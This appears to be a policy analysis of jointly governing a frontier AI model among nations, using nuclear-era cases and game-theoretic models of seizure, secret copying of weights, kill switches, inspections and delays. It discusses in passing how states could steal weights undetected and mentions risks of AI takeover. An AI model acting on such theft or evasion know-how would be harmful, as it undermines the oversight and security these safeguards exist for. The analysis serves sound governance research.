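The report acknowledged that other countries were worried because all the important plants were in the United States, which left them to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The plan would have changed this only gradually. The agency would begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials everywhere, while the American plants and bombs stayed where they were. The report reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during this transition, their country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

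Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international agency but added punishments for countries that broke the rules. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a control system was working.

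Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which a treaty would first ban nuclear weapons and require states to destroy existing ones, and controls would follow. He also refused to give up the veto. The Americans feared that they would disarm and then find that the Soviet Union had cheated, and a veto would have let the country most likely to be punished block the punishment. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while its rival kept the bomb, and it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. It was also already working on its own bomb.

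In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to pass the Security Council, and the talks had deadlocked by 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow would have accepted the proposal without Baruch's changes. His changes made it harder to accept, but the original proposal already gave the United States a head start during the transition.

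No country ever hosted one of the agency's plants, so the idea that balance protects against seizure remains untested. The negotiations suggest that agreeing on the final arrangement isn't enough. A country that already has the best AI model would probably want to keep it until the safeguards were working, and a rival might refuse inspections in the meantime.

### A shareholder without uranium

At Eurodif, a shared uranium enrichment plant in France, the danger turned out to be that partners could be cut off from the supply. The company dates from 1973 and enriched uranium by raising the share of the type that reactors use. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists the partners as France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. France ran the plant under French law and kept the technology to itself. The others provided money and expected enriched uranium in return.

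Iran's stake was indirect. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40 per cent of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif:

0.40 × 0.25 = 10 per cent

In 1974 the Shah also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant. The loan gave Iran the right to buy 10 per cent of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Iran's new leaders had little interest in nuclear power at first, so they cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

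A long legal dispute followed. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, and French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled contracts. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1989) records that the companies asked a court whether they could take the money from the loan repayments. France repaid $330 million of the loan in 1986, according to an Iranian announcement in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest.

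By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but the French ministry says the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. After the UN imposed sanctions in December 2006, France also stopped paying Iran dividends.

In a 2010 letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, Iran called it astonishing that it had never received any enrichment services from Eurodif, although it owned a tenth of the company and had made a billion-dollar loan. The IAEA circulated the letter as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). The letter did not mention that Iran had cancelled the deal itself. Eurodif is therefore a poor example of a host betraying a loyal partner, but a fairly good example of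 how little a share is worth when relations break down. France didn't have to seize anything, because the plant was already on its territory and under its law.

The arrangement protected the technology. Iran never worked in the plant, so it had little chance to learn the process there or divert material. But this also left Iran without an alternative, and Arms Control Today reports that Iran uses the episode to argue for enriching uranium at home. A member of an AI project that lost access might draw the same conclusion and build its own model, which a joint project is partly meant to make unnecessary.

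### Fuel of last resort

The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the usual raw material for reactor fuel, for countries whose supply fails. That is typically enough to fill one 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, which is stored at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan operates the site and is responsible for its security. Donors pledged $150 million, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

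A country has to meet several conditions before it can buy from the bank:

- It must belong to the IAEA and have lost its supply because of exceptional circumstances.
- It must be unable to get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material, and be complying with it.
- It must be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* adds.

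These rules make sense for uranium that a buyer could enrich further for a bomb, but they also exclude some of the countries most likely to lose their suppliers. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and while in breach, Iran could not have used the bank to replace Eurodif's uranium.

Nobody has ever asked for uranium from the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, according to the operator of the plant that stores it, in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The reason is unclear. The bank may discourage suppliers from withholding fuel to pressure a buyer, since the buyer could turn to the bank instead, or the ordinary market may work well enough. The bank is also small and could not supply a country with many reactors for long.

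The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan began operating in December 2019, nine years after the agency's board authorised it. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to negotiate transit through Russia and China. The first delivery, from France, took more than four weeks. A power station may be able to wait that long for fuel, but a hospital could not wait that long to regain access to its AI model.

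Kazakhstan's record as a host may have earned it some trust. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June 2026 that the country had been mentioned as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium under a deal with the United States.

### Possession, time and detection

The table compares the five cases with a shared model. Only Thor's 15 minutes is a recorded figure, and the other times are rough judgements.

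| Case | Who has physical possession | Time needed to exploit a seizure | How easily others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | British crews, with American officers guarding the warheads | As little as 15 minutes, if the crew could get around the American key | Very easily |
| American bombs in allied states | American guards on an allied base | Depends on the lock, perhaps a long time | Very easily, since guards would report it or fall silent |
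| Acheson-Lilienthal plants | The agency's staff, inside a host country | Probably months, to make bombs in quantity | Very easily |
| Eurodif | France | None for a cut-off, because France could just refuse to deliver | Immediately, by the partner that got no uranium |
| Fuel bank | A Kazakh operator, on the IAEA's behalf | Long, since the uranium needs more processing for either fuel or bombs | Easily, by counting the cylinders |
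| Shared AI model | The host's data centres | Hours, for a thief with suitable chips | Perhaps never, if the thief makes a secret copy |

In every nuclear case, the host could have overpowered the few foreigners, if any, on its territory. The other partners were protected mostly because they would have noticed a seizure and, in several cases, would have had time to act. The Thor missiles left almost no time to act, but Britain and the United States were close allies who expected to fight on the same side. Partners sharing an AI model could have just as little time, and they might not notice a theft at all.

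Nuclear fuel arrangements are a closer match for shared AI when a partner is cut off, because the partner notices immediately when uranium deliveries or the model's answers stop. The experience of Eurodif and the fuel bank therefore applies fairly directly to a member that loses access to a model.

### Nothing goes missing

The nuclear comparison fails mainly because a model, unlike a bomb or a tonne of uranium, can be copied. The fuel bank's stock came in 60 cylinders, each holding about 1.5 tonnes, so an inspector can detect a stolen cylinder by counting. If a host copies a model, the original is still in place and its hash still matches, so inspecting it would not reveal the copy.

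Copying also removes the link between how much a thief takes and how much it gains. A country that seized one of the 50 bombs in Turkey would have gained only that bomb, but a country that copies one set of weights has the whole model and can make as many further copies as it likes. It can also use the model repeatedly, whereas a missile can be used only once and a reactor uses up its fuel. An owner can recover a stolen warhead, but a thief that returns a stolen file may have kept another copy.

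This also undermines the 1946 solution of giving every country a plant, which made sense because each plant could produce only its own output. Anyone who holds a readable copy of the weights can secretly make more copies. The chips are more like the plants, so spreading the data centres among the members would be a better way to apply the idea than giving each member a copy of the weights.

The closest nuclear counterpart to the weights may be knowledge. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* noted that people could pass on the theory behind the bomb by word of mouth or in a note, and it expected the American monopoly on that knowledge to end. It sought security by controlling uranium and plants, because a country with all the theory would still need many years to build a weapon. Controlling chips gives less protection, because stolen weights are a finished product and a single machine may be enough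 to run them.

Copying does make escrow easier, though. The fuel bank could fill one large reactor, so if two countries needed it at once, one might get nothing. A single deposited model could serve every member that had lost access, as long as each had the chips to run it.

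## Would these safeguards reassure rival states?

The safeguards would probably reassure America's allies about much of what they fear. They would reassure the United States and China far less, because neither could rule out that the other had a secret copy. To reassure a partner, a safeguard has to make it clear in advance that breaking the agreement wouldn't be worthwhile, which gets harder as the model becomes more valuable.

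### Two gunslingers

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A promise to leave each other alone would suit them both, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because they can punish cheating the next time, but a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and can't retaliate.

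Fearon argues that two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to trust a deal, because one of them will later have a reason to break it, even if its intentions are friendly today.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, fast shifts in power are what make such situations dangerous. Suppose that two states are dividing some territory, that a war would destroy a fraction *d* of its value, and that one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise by *D*. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

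*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, this happens when the rising state's chance of winning grows by more than 25 percentage points. The rising state would promise not to exploit its new strength, but once strong, it would have no reason to keep that promise. Sole control of a frontier model might one day shift power by that much, and far faster than economic growth usually does.

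### When keeping the deal pays

For a host state, the problem comes down to one condition. It will keep the agreement if

*V* > *G* − *p* × *L*

where *V* is the value of staying in the project, *G* is the gain from seizing the model, *p* is the chance that the partners detect the seizure, and *L* is the penalty they would then impose. The numbers below are invented and use an arbitrary unit of value:

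| | Useful model | Decisive model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying (*V*) | 100 | 100 |
| Gain from seizure (*G*) | 150 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 80% | 80% |
| Penalty (*L*) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of breaking the deal | 150 − 80 = 70 | 1,000 − 80 = 920 |

With the useful model, the host does better by staying in the deal. With the decisive model, it would break the deal even if its partners were certain to notice, because a gain of 1,000 minus the penalty of 100 still leaves 900. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 1,125, more than eleven times the original, to deter the host.

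The penalty also deters the host only if the partners impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If the partners punished only half of the seizures they detected, the expected penalty for taking the useful model would fall from 80 to 40. Breaking the deal would then be worth 110, and the host would no longer have a reason to keep it.

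When the prize is very large, making a seizure likely to fail works better than punishing it. If locks and sealed chips left the host with only a 15 per cent chance of getting a usable copy of the decisive model, its expected gain from seizing it would fall from 1,000 to 150, and it would keep the deal.

The partners can make these calculations too. They might accept that the condition holds for this year's model but expect it to fail for the model after next, and refuse to pay for either.

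### Half the chips and nine switches

One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains so they had less reason to attack. Spreading the data centres works similarly, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed the same for nuclear plants.

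Under Forethought's plan, if the United States seized everything on its territory, it would get half of the project's chips. The other eight founders could unlock the weights with six of their own key shares and run the model on the other half. A successful seizure would then leave two groups with the model instead of one. But the United States has far more chips outside the project than its partners do. Each additional site also gives another country's police physical access to the machines.

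The kill switches are meant to make a seized data centre useless. They may deter a host that needs those particular machines, but a switch that any founder can use alone creates a new danger. Suppose that each of the nine founders has a 5 per cent chance per year of using it in a quarrel or by mistake. The chance that the project stops at least once in a year is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 per cent

A founder could threaten to use its switch whenever it wanted a larger share of the computing time, without having to actually use it.

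If a shutdown required four founders to agree, and they decided independently, the chance of four or more wanting a shutdown in the same year would be below 0.1 per cent. Four of the other eight could still stop a host that had seized the model, so a threshold seems clearly better than nine separate switches. The switches could also be limited to the chips used for training and research. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar division for vetoes, so that a dispute over the next model wouldn't shut down critical systems running on the current one.

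Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might refuse the switches altogether, and describes a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy about 22 per cent of the founders' chips, and one acting alone about 3 per cent on average. This would remove nearly all the danger of one member halting everything, but also most of the deterrent.

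A shutdown switch would not stop a host that planned a seizure carefully, because the host would first copy the weights to machines elsewhere that the partners couldn't turn off.

### Which fear each safeguard eases

The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard affects the members' five fears.

| Safeguard | Open seizure | Secret copying | Cut-off | Secret extra use | Hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
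| Divided key | Helps while the weights are in storage | Helps while the weights are in storage | Makes it easier | No effect | No effect |
| Escrow | Little effect | Slightly worse | Helps members that have chips | No effect | No effect |
| Model splitting | Helps until the host retrains the missing parts | Helps until the host retrains the missing parts | Makes it easier | Helps | Helps against later retraining |
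| Sealed chips | Help if a state can't open them | Help if a state can't open them | Make it easier if their rules expire | Help | Help against later retraining |
| A local copy for each member | Helps, since the others keep theirs | Much worse | Helps | Worse | No effect |
| Usage logs and inspections | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Help at known sites | Little effect |
| Joint review of training | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |
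| Spread of data centres | Helps | Slightly worse | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Kill switches | Help | No effect | Make it easier | No effect | No effect |

Several of the protections against seizure make a cut-off easier because they work by letting some members withhold something from the others. Only a divided key, model splitting and sealed chips protect much against secret copying, and none of them is yet reliable against a large host state.

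### A balance of power, or only survival

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise states might make each other about AI. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any one state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state pull ahead as long as its AI didn't threaten other states' independence, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

States could try to preserve the balance by limiting the size of models, the computing power used to train them, or the total number of chips in data centres. Limits on training are easier to check than limits on ability, but better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. A state with more chips could also run more AI systems to search for such algorithms.

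States could also agree to share their leading models. Sealed chips might block a new model from running until its owner had given it to the other states, although Aarne and Petrie think this would need a trusted third party, similar to an escrow agent. The receiving state could use the model privately on its own sealed chips without being able to extract the weights, and the owner couldn't take the model back. This would be much better than an account on a foreign server for a member that fears losing access.

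Another option is mutual vetoes, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. The weaker side could then bargain for a slower pace or for access to the technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a proposal in which states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but they consider mutual vetoes less explosive. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* combines the two ideas and would let states escalate from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. Aarne and Petrie also list a single shared project for all frontier development among their balance-of-power options, but call it a significant political ask.

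A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leading state than a balance of power would. The leading state might promise not to build advanced missile defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union largely did in a 1972 treaty (the United States withdrew thirty years later). Promising not to use technologies that nobody has thought of yet is much harder. Other states might have to monitor the leader's entire research effort to check that it was keeping its promise, and by the time a new weapon appeared they might be too weak to object. Leading states would therefore prefer sovereignty guarantees, while weaker states have reason to demand a balance of power early, when they still have some leverage.

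### A game between two blocs

To see whether such agreements could last, Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one bloc breaks it and the other finds out, both race to build the strongest AI, and the race may end in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. The agreement is stable if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

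Here *W* is the value of winning the race (losing is worth zero), *c* is the chance of catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Agreement holds if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the first row reasonable and conclude that an agreement could be stable. They doubt that a state that cheated could reach a 74 per cent chance of winning if the other side noticed quickly. But the result depends heavily on *W*, the value of winning. They say that *W* would lie between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount gained. A bloc that breaks the agreement first should have at least an even chance of winning against an equal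 rival. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the agreement would therefore fail if *W* exceeded about 2.2, however quickly the other side noticed.

A bloc that is already ahead may not want to join. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. The weaker bloc could offer concessions to make up the difference.

(Aarne and Petrie also write that no chance of winning would tempt a state if *c* exceeded 1/*W*. By their own formula, the cut-off should be 1 − 1/*W*. For *W* = 1.5, that is one third rather than two thirds.)

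Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their game is highly simplified. Conquest by a rival counts as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would presumably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold in the first row would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. Any detected violation also ends the agreement, whereas real states would argue over refused inspections and small breaches. Finally, a high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a state that was certain to win, which they call unrealistic because such a state could use some of its lead to proceed more carefully. They still expect the main conclusions to hold in a more detailed version.

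For a shared model, the crucial number is *q*, which could rise well above 74 per cent if the host had a secret copy. The host might then have months before anyone reacted, whereas openly seizing the data centres would alert everyone on the first day.

For the same reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips themselves. If one side finds a way around the rules built into its chips, it can race ahead while the other side is still bound by them. A host that broke into its own sealed chips would have that advantage over its partners.

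### Inspectors who see too much

Verification only helps if states allow it, and they often refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learned to attack or outbuild the other. If one state needs inspections with at least a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the other feels safe only with inspections that have at most a 50 per cent chance, they can't agree on any level.

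After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed them because it believed the United States would exploit them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

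Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state is arming, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If monitoring is perfect, a state that starts to arm gains no more than it would have without a deal, because its rival sees what it is doing and responds just as it would have anyway.

This result doesn't apply to a shared model. A host that seizes the model takes something its partners helped build with their money and engineers, so even with perfect detection, the partners could end up worse off than if they had never joined.

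Inspections inside the project should be fairly easy to accept. Aarne and Petrie note that security and privacy wouldn't conflict within a shared project in the way they do between separate ones. Coe and Vaynman's argument is a reason to put the project in its own buildings, far from military computers, where inspectors would find few other secrets. Inspections outside those buildings would be much harder to accept. To show that it had no secret copy of the model, the United States would have to let foreigners search its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories for eight or sixteen chips, and it would almost certainly refuse.

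Chips also serve peaceful and military purposes equally well. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a dilemma for arms control, because states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Scher and Thiergart offer a partial solution in which inspectors limit how fast data enters and leaves a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still produce text answers but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. This could reassure a rival about secret training, but a stolen copy of the model could still answer questions within the limit.

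### More members, more leaks

Forethought lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of an international project, because more countries would take part. Each government would bring its own staff, contractors and spies, and an outside state would need to find only one weak point. Some critics think this risk is serious enough to rule out a multinational project.

Forethought's researchers have replied that the project could limit its membership, require its contractors to meet strict security standards, and share only some of the technology. Intelsat's members shared all their technical information, but members of an AI project could hold encrypted pieces of the weights instead. The researchers also argue that some spread of the technology might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power. Member countries would also have less reason to build their own frontier models,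 which they might protect badly or publish.

The last argument seems the strongest to me. A fair comparison would be between one joint project with staff from nine countries and several national projects, each with its own weights to steal. Storing the weights in encrypted pieces protects them well, but engineers can still take home what they know about the training methods. The argument also holds only if members trust the joint project enough to give up their own models. A country that keeps a national project as insurance still adds staff who could leak information from the joint project, and it gives thieves a second target.

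### American allies

The United States is fairly likely to have good reason to keep a deal with allies such as Japan or the Netherlands while the model is useful but not decisive. It would benefit from their money, researchers and chip machinery for years, and would lose much of that if it seized the model. Forethought argues that allies could also bar their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. It recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, so they can bargain together.

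These allies worry more about being cut off than about an invasion of a data centre. On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order that shut down Anthropic's newest models, two Dutch members of parliament, Klos and Dassen (2026), tabled *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*. They wrote that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions, and asked the government to help build up Europe's own capacity. In the government's later reply to questions from parliament, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, Aerdts (2026) confirmed that European users had lost access through a domestic American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal.

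Escrow and local copies would protect allies against losing access to the model, and allies could probably accept a somewhat higher risk of theft in exchange for that. A divided key and a kill switch that requires several founders to agree would add some protection against a future American government with different intentions.

Not everyone thinks such promises would hold. *AI #132 Part 2*, a commentary, asks why anyone would trust a government not to nationalise an AGI project, and cites the US Government's recent treatment of the chipmaker Intel as evidence that Washington can suddenly break norms even in ordinary times. That doubt is a good reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on goodwill. If the members came to believe that the next model would be decisive, *G* would grow for the United States, and a friendly history might no longer outweigh it.

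### The United States and China

Nearly every term in the condition is worse between rivals. Staying in the project is worth less because the two countries share fewer interests. The gain from sole control is larger because each might use the model against the other. Penalties are weaker because the two already restrict each other's trade in chips and minerals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, describes a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

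Forethought's plan would give China very little protection. China could join as a non-founding member and buy equity, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this more likely. But only the founders would hold parts of the weights and have access to the kill switches. If China bought equity, it would help pay for a model that the United States and eight of its partners could unlock without China's involvement.

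There are still some grounds for optimism. When the condition in Aarne and Petrie's game is met, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. Fearon thinks a small number of states could easily solve that kind of problem by talking. The superpowers also accepted inspections while negotiating their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, this became possible once the superpowers saw inspections as less of a security risk. Vaynman's new book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by the New Books Network (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can open the way to arms control between adversaries. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres now, without new technology, if governments let them in.

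Chinese officials have called for international cooperation on AI, but not for joint custody. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a summit in South Korea that November. The proposal was mainly about common rules and wider access to the technology. A project with nine founders allied to or closely aligned with the United States looks much like what Li warned against.

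In September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and suggested a new international body that could verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China did not sign, but neither did the United States, the UK, France, Japan or India.

An agreement to limit two separate national projects would probably suit these rivals better than a shared model. Each side could accept limits on chips or training and let the other verify them. Cheating would still be possible, but neither side would be storing a jointly built model on the other's territory. If the agreement collapsed, each would keep its own model and chips.

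## What would joint custody cost in speed and in safety research?

Joint custody would probably slow a project more through decision-making than through computing. Chips that hide the weights slow training by roughly a tenth, but a project whose members had to agree on every important step could spend more than half the year waiting. Safety research would suffer if researchers could no longer examine the model's internals, and some of the best ways to find dangerous behaviour need the same access that a thief would want.

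### Slower chips and slower researchers

AI research needs people to think of experiments and chips to run them, so losing some of either slows it less than proportionally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

Labour includes research work done by AI. The model is rough, but it allows a comparison of the costs:

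| Effect of the safeguards | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Each training step takes 13% longer | 95% of normal |
| Researchers get 20% less done | 88% |
| Both | 84% |
| Every calculation needs 24 times as much computing | 24% |

The first row uses the upper end of Asad and Grunseid's measurements for confidential computing. Losing a fifth of the researchers' productivity would slow progress more than twice as much. The last row uses the 2018 overhead for multi-party computation. With that overhead, a year's progress would take more than four years, though the model behind these estimates is hard to trust so far from normal conditions.

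### Keeping out foreign spies

Much of the security work would protect the weights from states outside the project, and a national project would need most of that work too. RAND grades such protection from one to five. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the fifth level, which must withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against such adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

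The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate this protection within six months of deciding to. Some of the work has to start years earlier, because chip makers must design security features into their chips and the buildings need shielding against electronic eavesdropping. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach this level.

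The financial cost is harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects substantial investments in hardware, software, staff and buildings, though some improvements could come fairly quickly. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to govern AI security and expect the strictest, government-enforced standards, to provide the most protection and cost the industry the most. As an illustration, a 10% increase in the price of the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would be about $2 billion.

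Vetting staff takes time as well. According to AI Frontiers, a standard US Government background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Thiergart (2025) called American clearances too slow for the industry and said that extreme compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs". In a joint project, each government might insist on vetting the others' staff. If nine governments took six months each, one after another, a new engineer would wait four and a half years. To avoid this delay, the members would have to accept each other's checks, or at least run them at the same time.

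Protection against outsiders can also conflict with protection against the host. Under the draft standard, the machines that hold readable weights sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. Splitting a model between Virginia and Germany, for example, might require sending hundreds of gigabits per second across the Atlantic, which would break the limit. The members would have to choose between one well-sealed building, which the host could seize, and several connected ones, which spies could attack more easily.

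### Forty decisions a year

Waiting for consent is the cost that belongs most clearly to joint custody. Suppose that the project has to make 40 decisions a year that need its members' approval, such as starting a training run, changing the safeguards or giving a new team access. Each takes five days, because officials in several capitals have to read the proposal and ask their experts. If the decisions come one after another and the work stops each time, the project loses

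40 × 5 = 200 days

That leaves 165 days for work, or 45 per cent of the year. This is the worst case, since engineers can usually do something else while they wait.

The members could avoid most of the delay by approving classes of action in advance. In January, for example, they might allow staff to restart a failed training run, run any test on an agreed list, and fix software faults that don't affect the weights or the safeguards. If 32 of the 40 decisions fell into such classes, the other eight would take 40 days.

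Even strict members would have to approve changes to the weights in bulk, because training changes them at every step. Members can only approve the recipe for a run, including the data, program and amount of computing. They could require a new decision whenever the model had grown by a certain factor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would require six, three and two checks respectively.

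Advance approval also creates a loophole, because a host could describe a forbidden change as a software fix. The staff should therefore log every action under an advance approval, and inspectors from other members should check a random sample. Copying readable weights to a new site should always need a separate decision, because nobody can undo the copying.

### A competitor that doesn't wait

Delay matters more when competitors are speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of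 the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more computing power for their experiments.

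Suppose that a joint project starts six months ahead of a competitor but bars AI agents from its research, so it stays at the old pace while the competitor speeds up. The lead would last:

| Competitor's pace | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace | 5 years |
| 1.4 times | 15 months |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | Just over 3 months |

The project could avoid this by using AI agents too. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting models write and run research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. The members could approve such experiments in advance, since nine governments couldn't consider each one.

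If both sides work at the same speed, only delays shrink the project's lead. A project that lost 200 days a year would use up a six-month lead in about 11 months, while one that lost 40 days a year would keep some of it for about four and a half years. But research may speed up, and at twice the old pace a 40-day delay would lose as much progress as an 80-day delay did before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, 40 days would be more than a tenth of the time left.

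A competitor also doesn't need to reinvent everything. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that any level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap to reach, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's.

### Time to slow down

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill treats slowness as partly an advantage. He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, to give it "breathing space" to slow down when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that so developers could stop and start.

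The argument is strong if the lead is secure. A project a year ahead of its rivals can spend three months investigating a worrying test result, unlike a company only two weeks ahead. Members would also feel less pressure to rush out dangerous military uses. But MacAskill himself lists bureaucracy among the plan's drawbacks and says it could cause the project to fall behind or make mistakes that let AI take over.

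Pausing at a dangerous moment is also much more useful than waiting for signatures all year. If the project starts with a six-month lead and loses 40 days to routine approvals in its first year, it still has almost five months for a pause. Losing 200 days would leave it no lead to use when a test reveals something frightening. The members should therefore make ordinary decisions quickly so that they have time for the difficult ones.

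### What safety researchers need to open

Anyone with an account can study a model's answers, but some safety research needs white-box access, which means access to the weights and to what happens inside the model:

- In interpretability research, scientists record a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, and try to find out what they represent.
- In fine-tuning tests, they train a copy further to see how easily somebody could remove its safeguards, or whether it has abilities it didn't show before.
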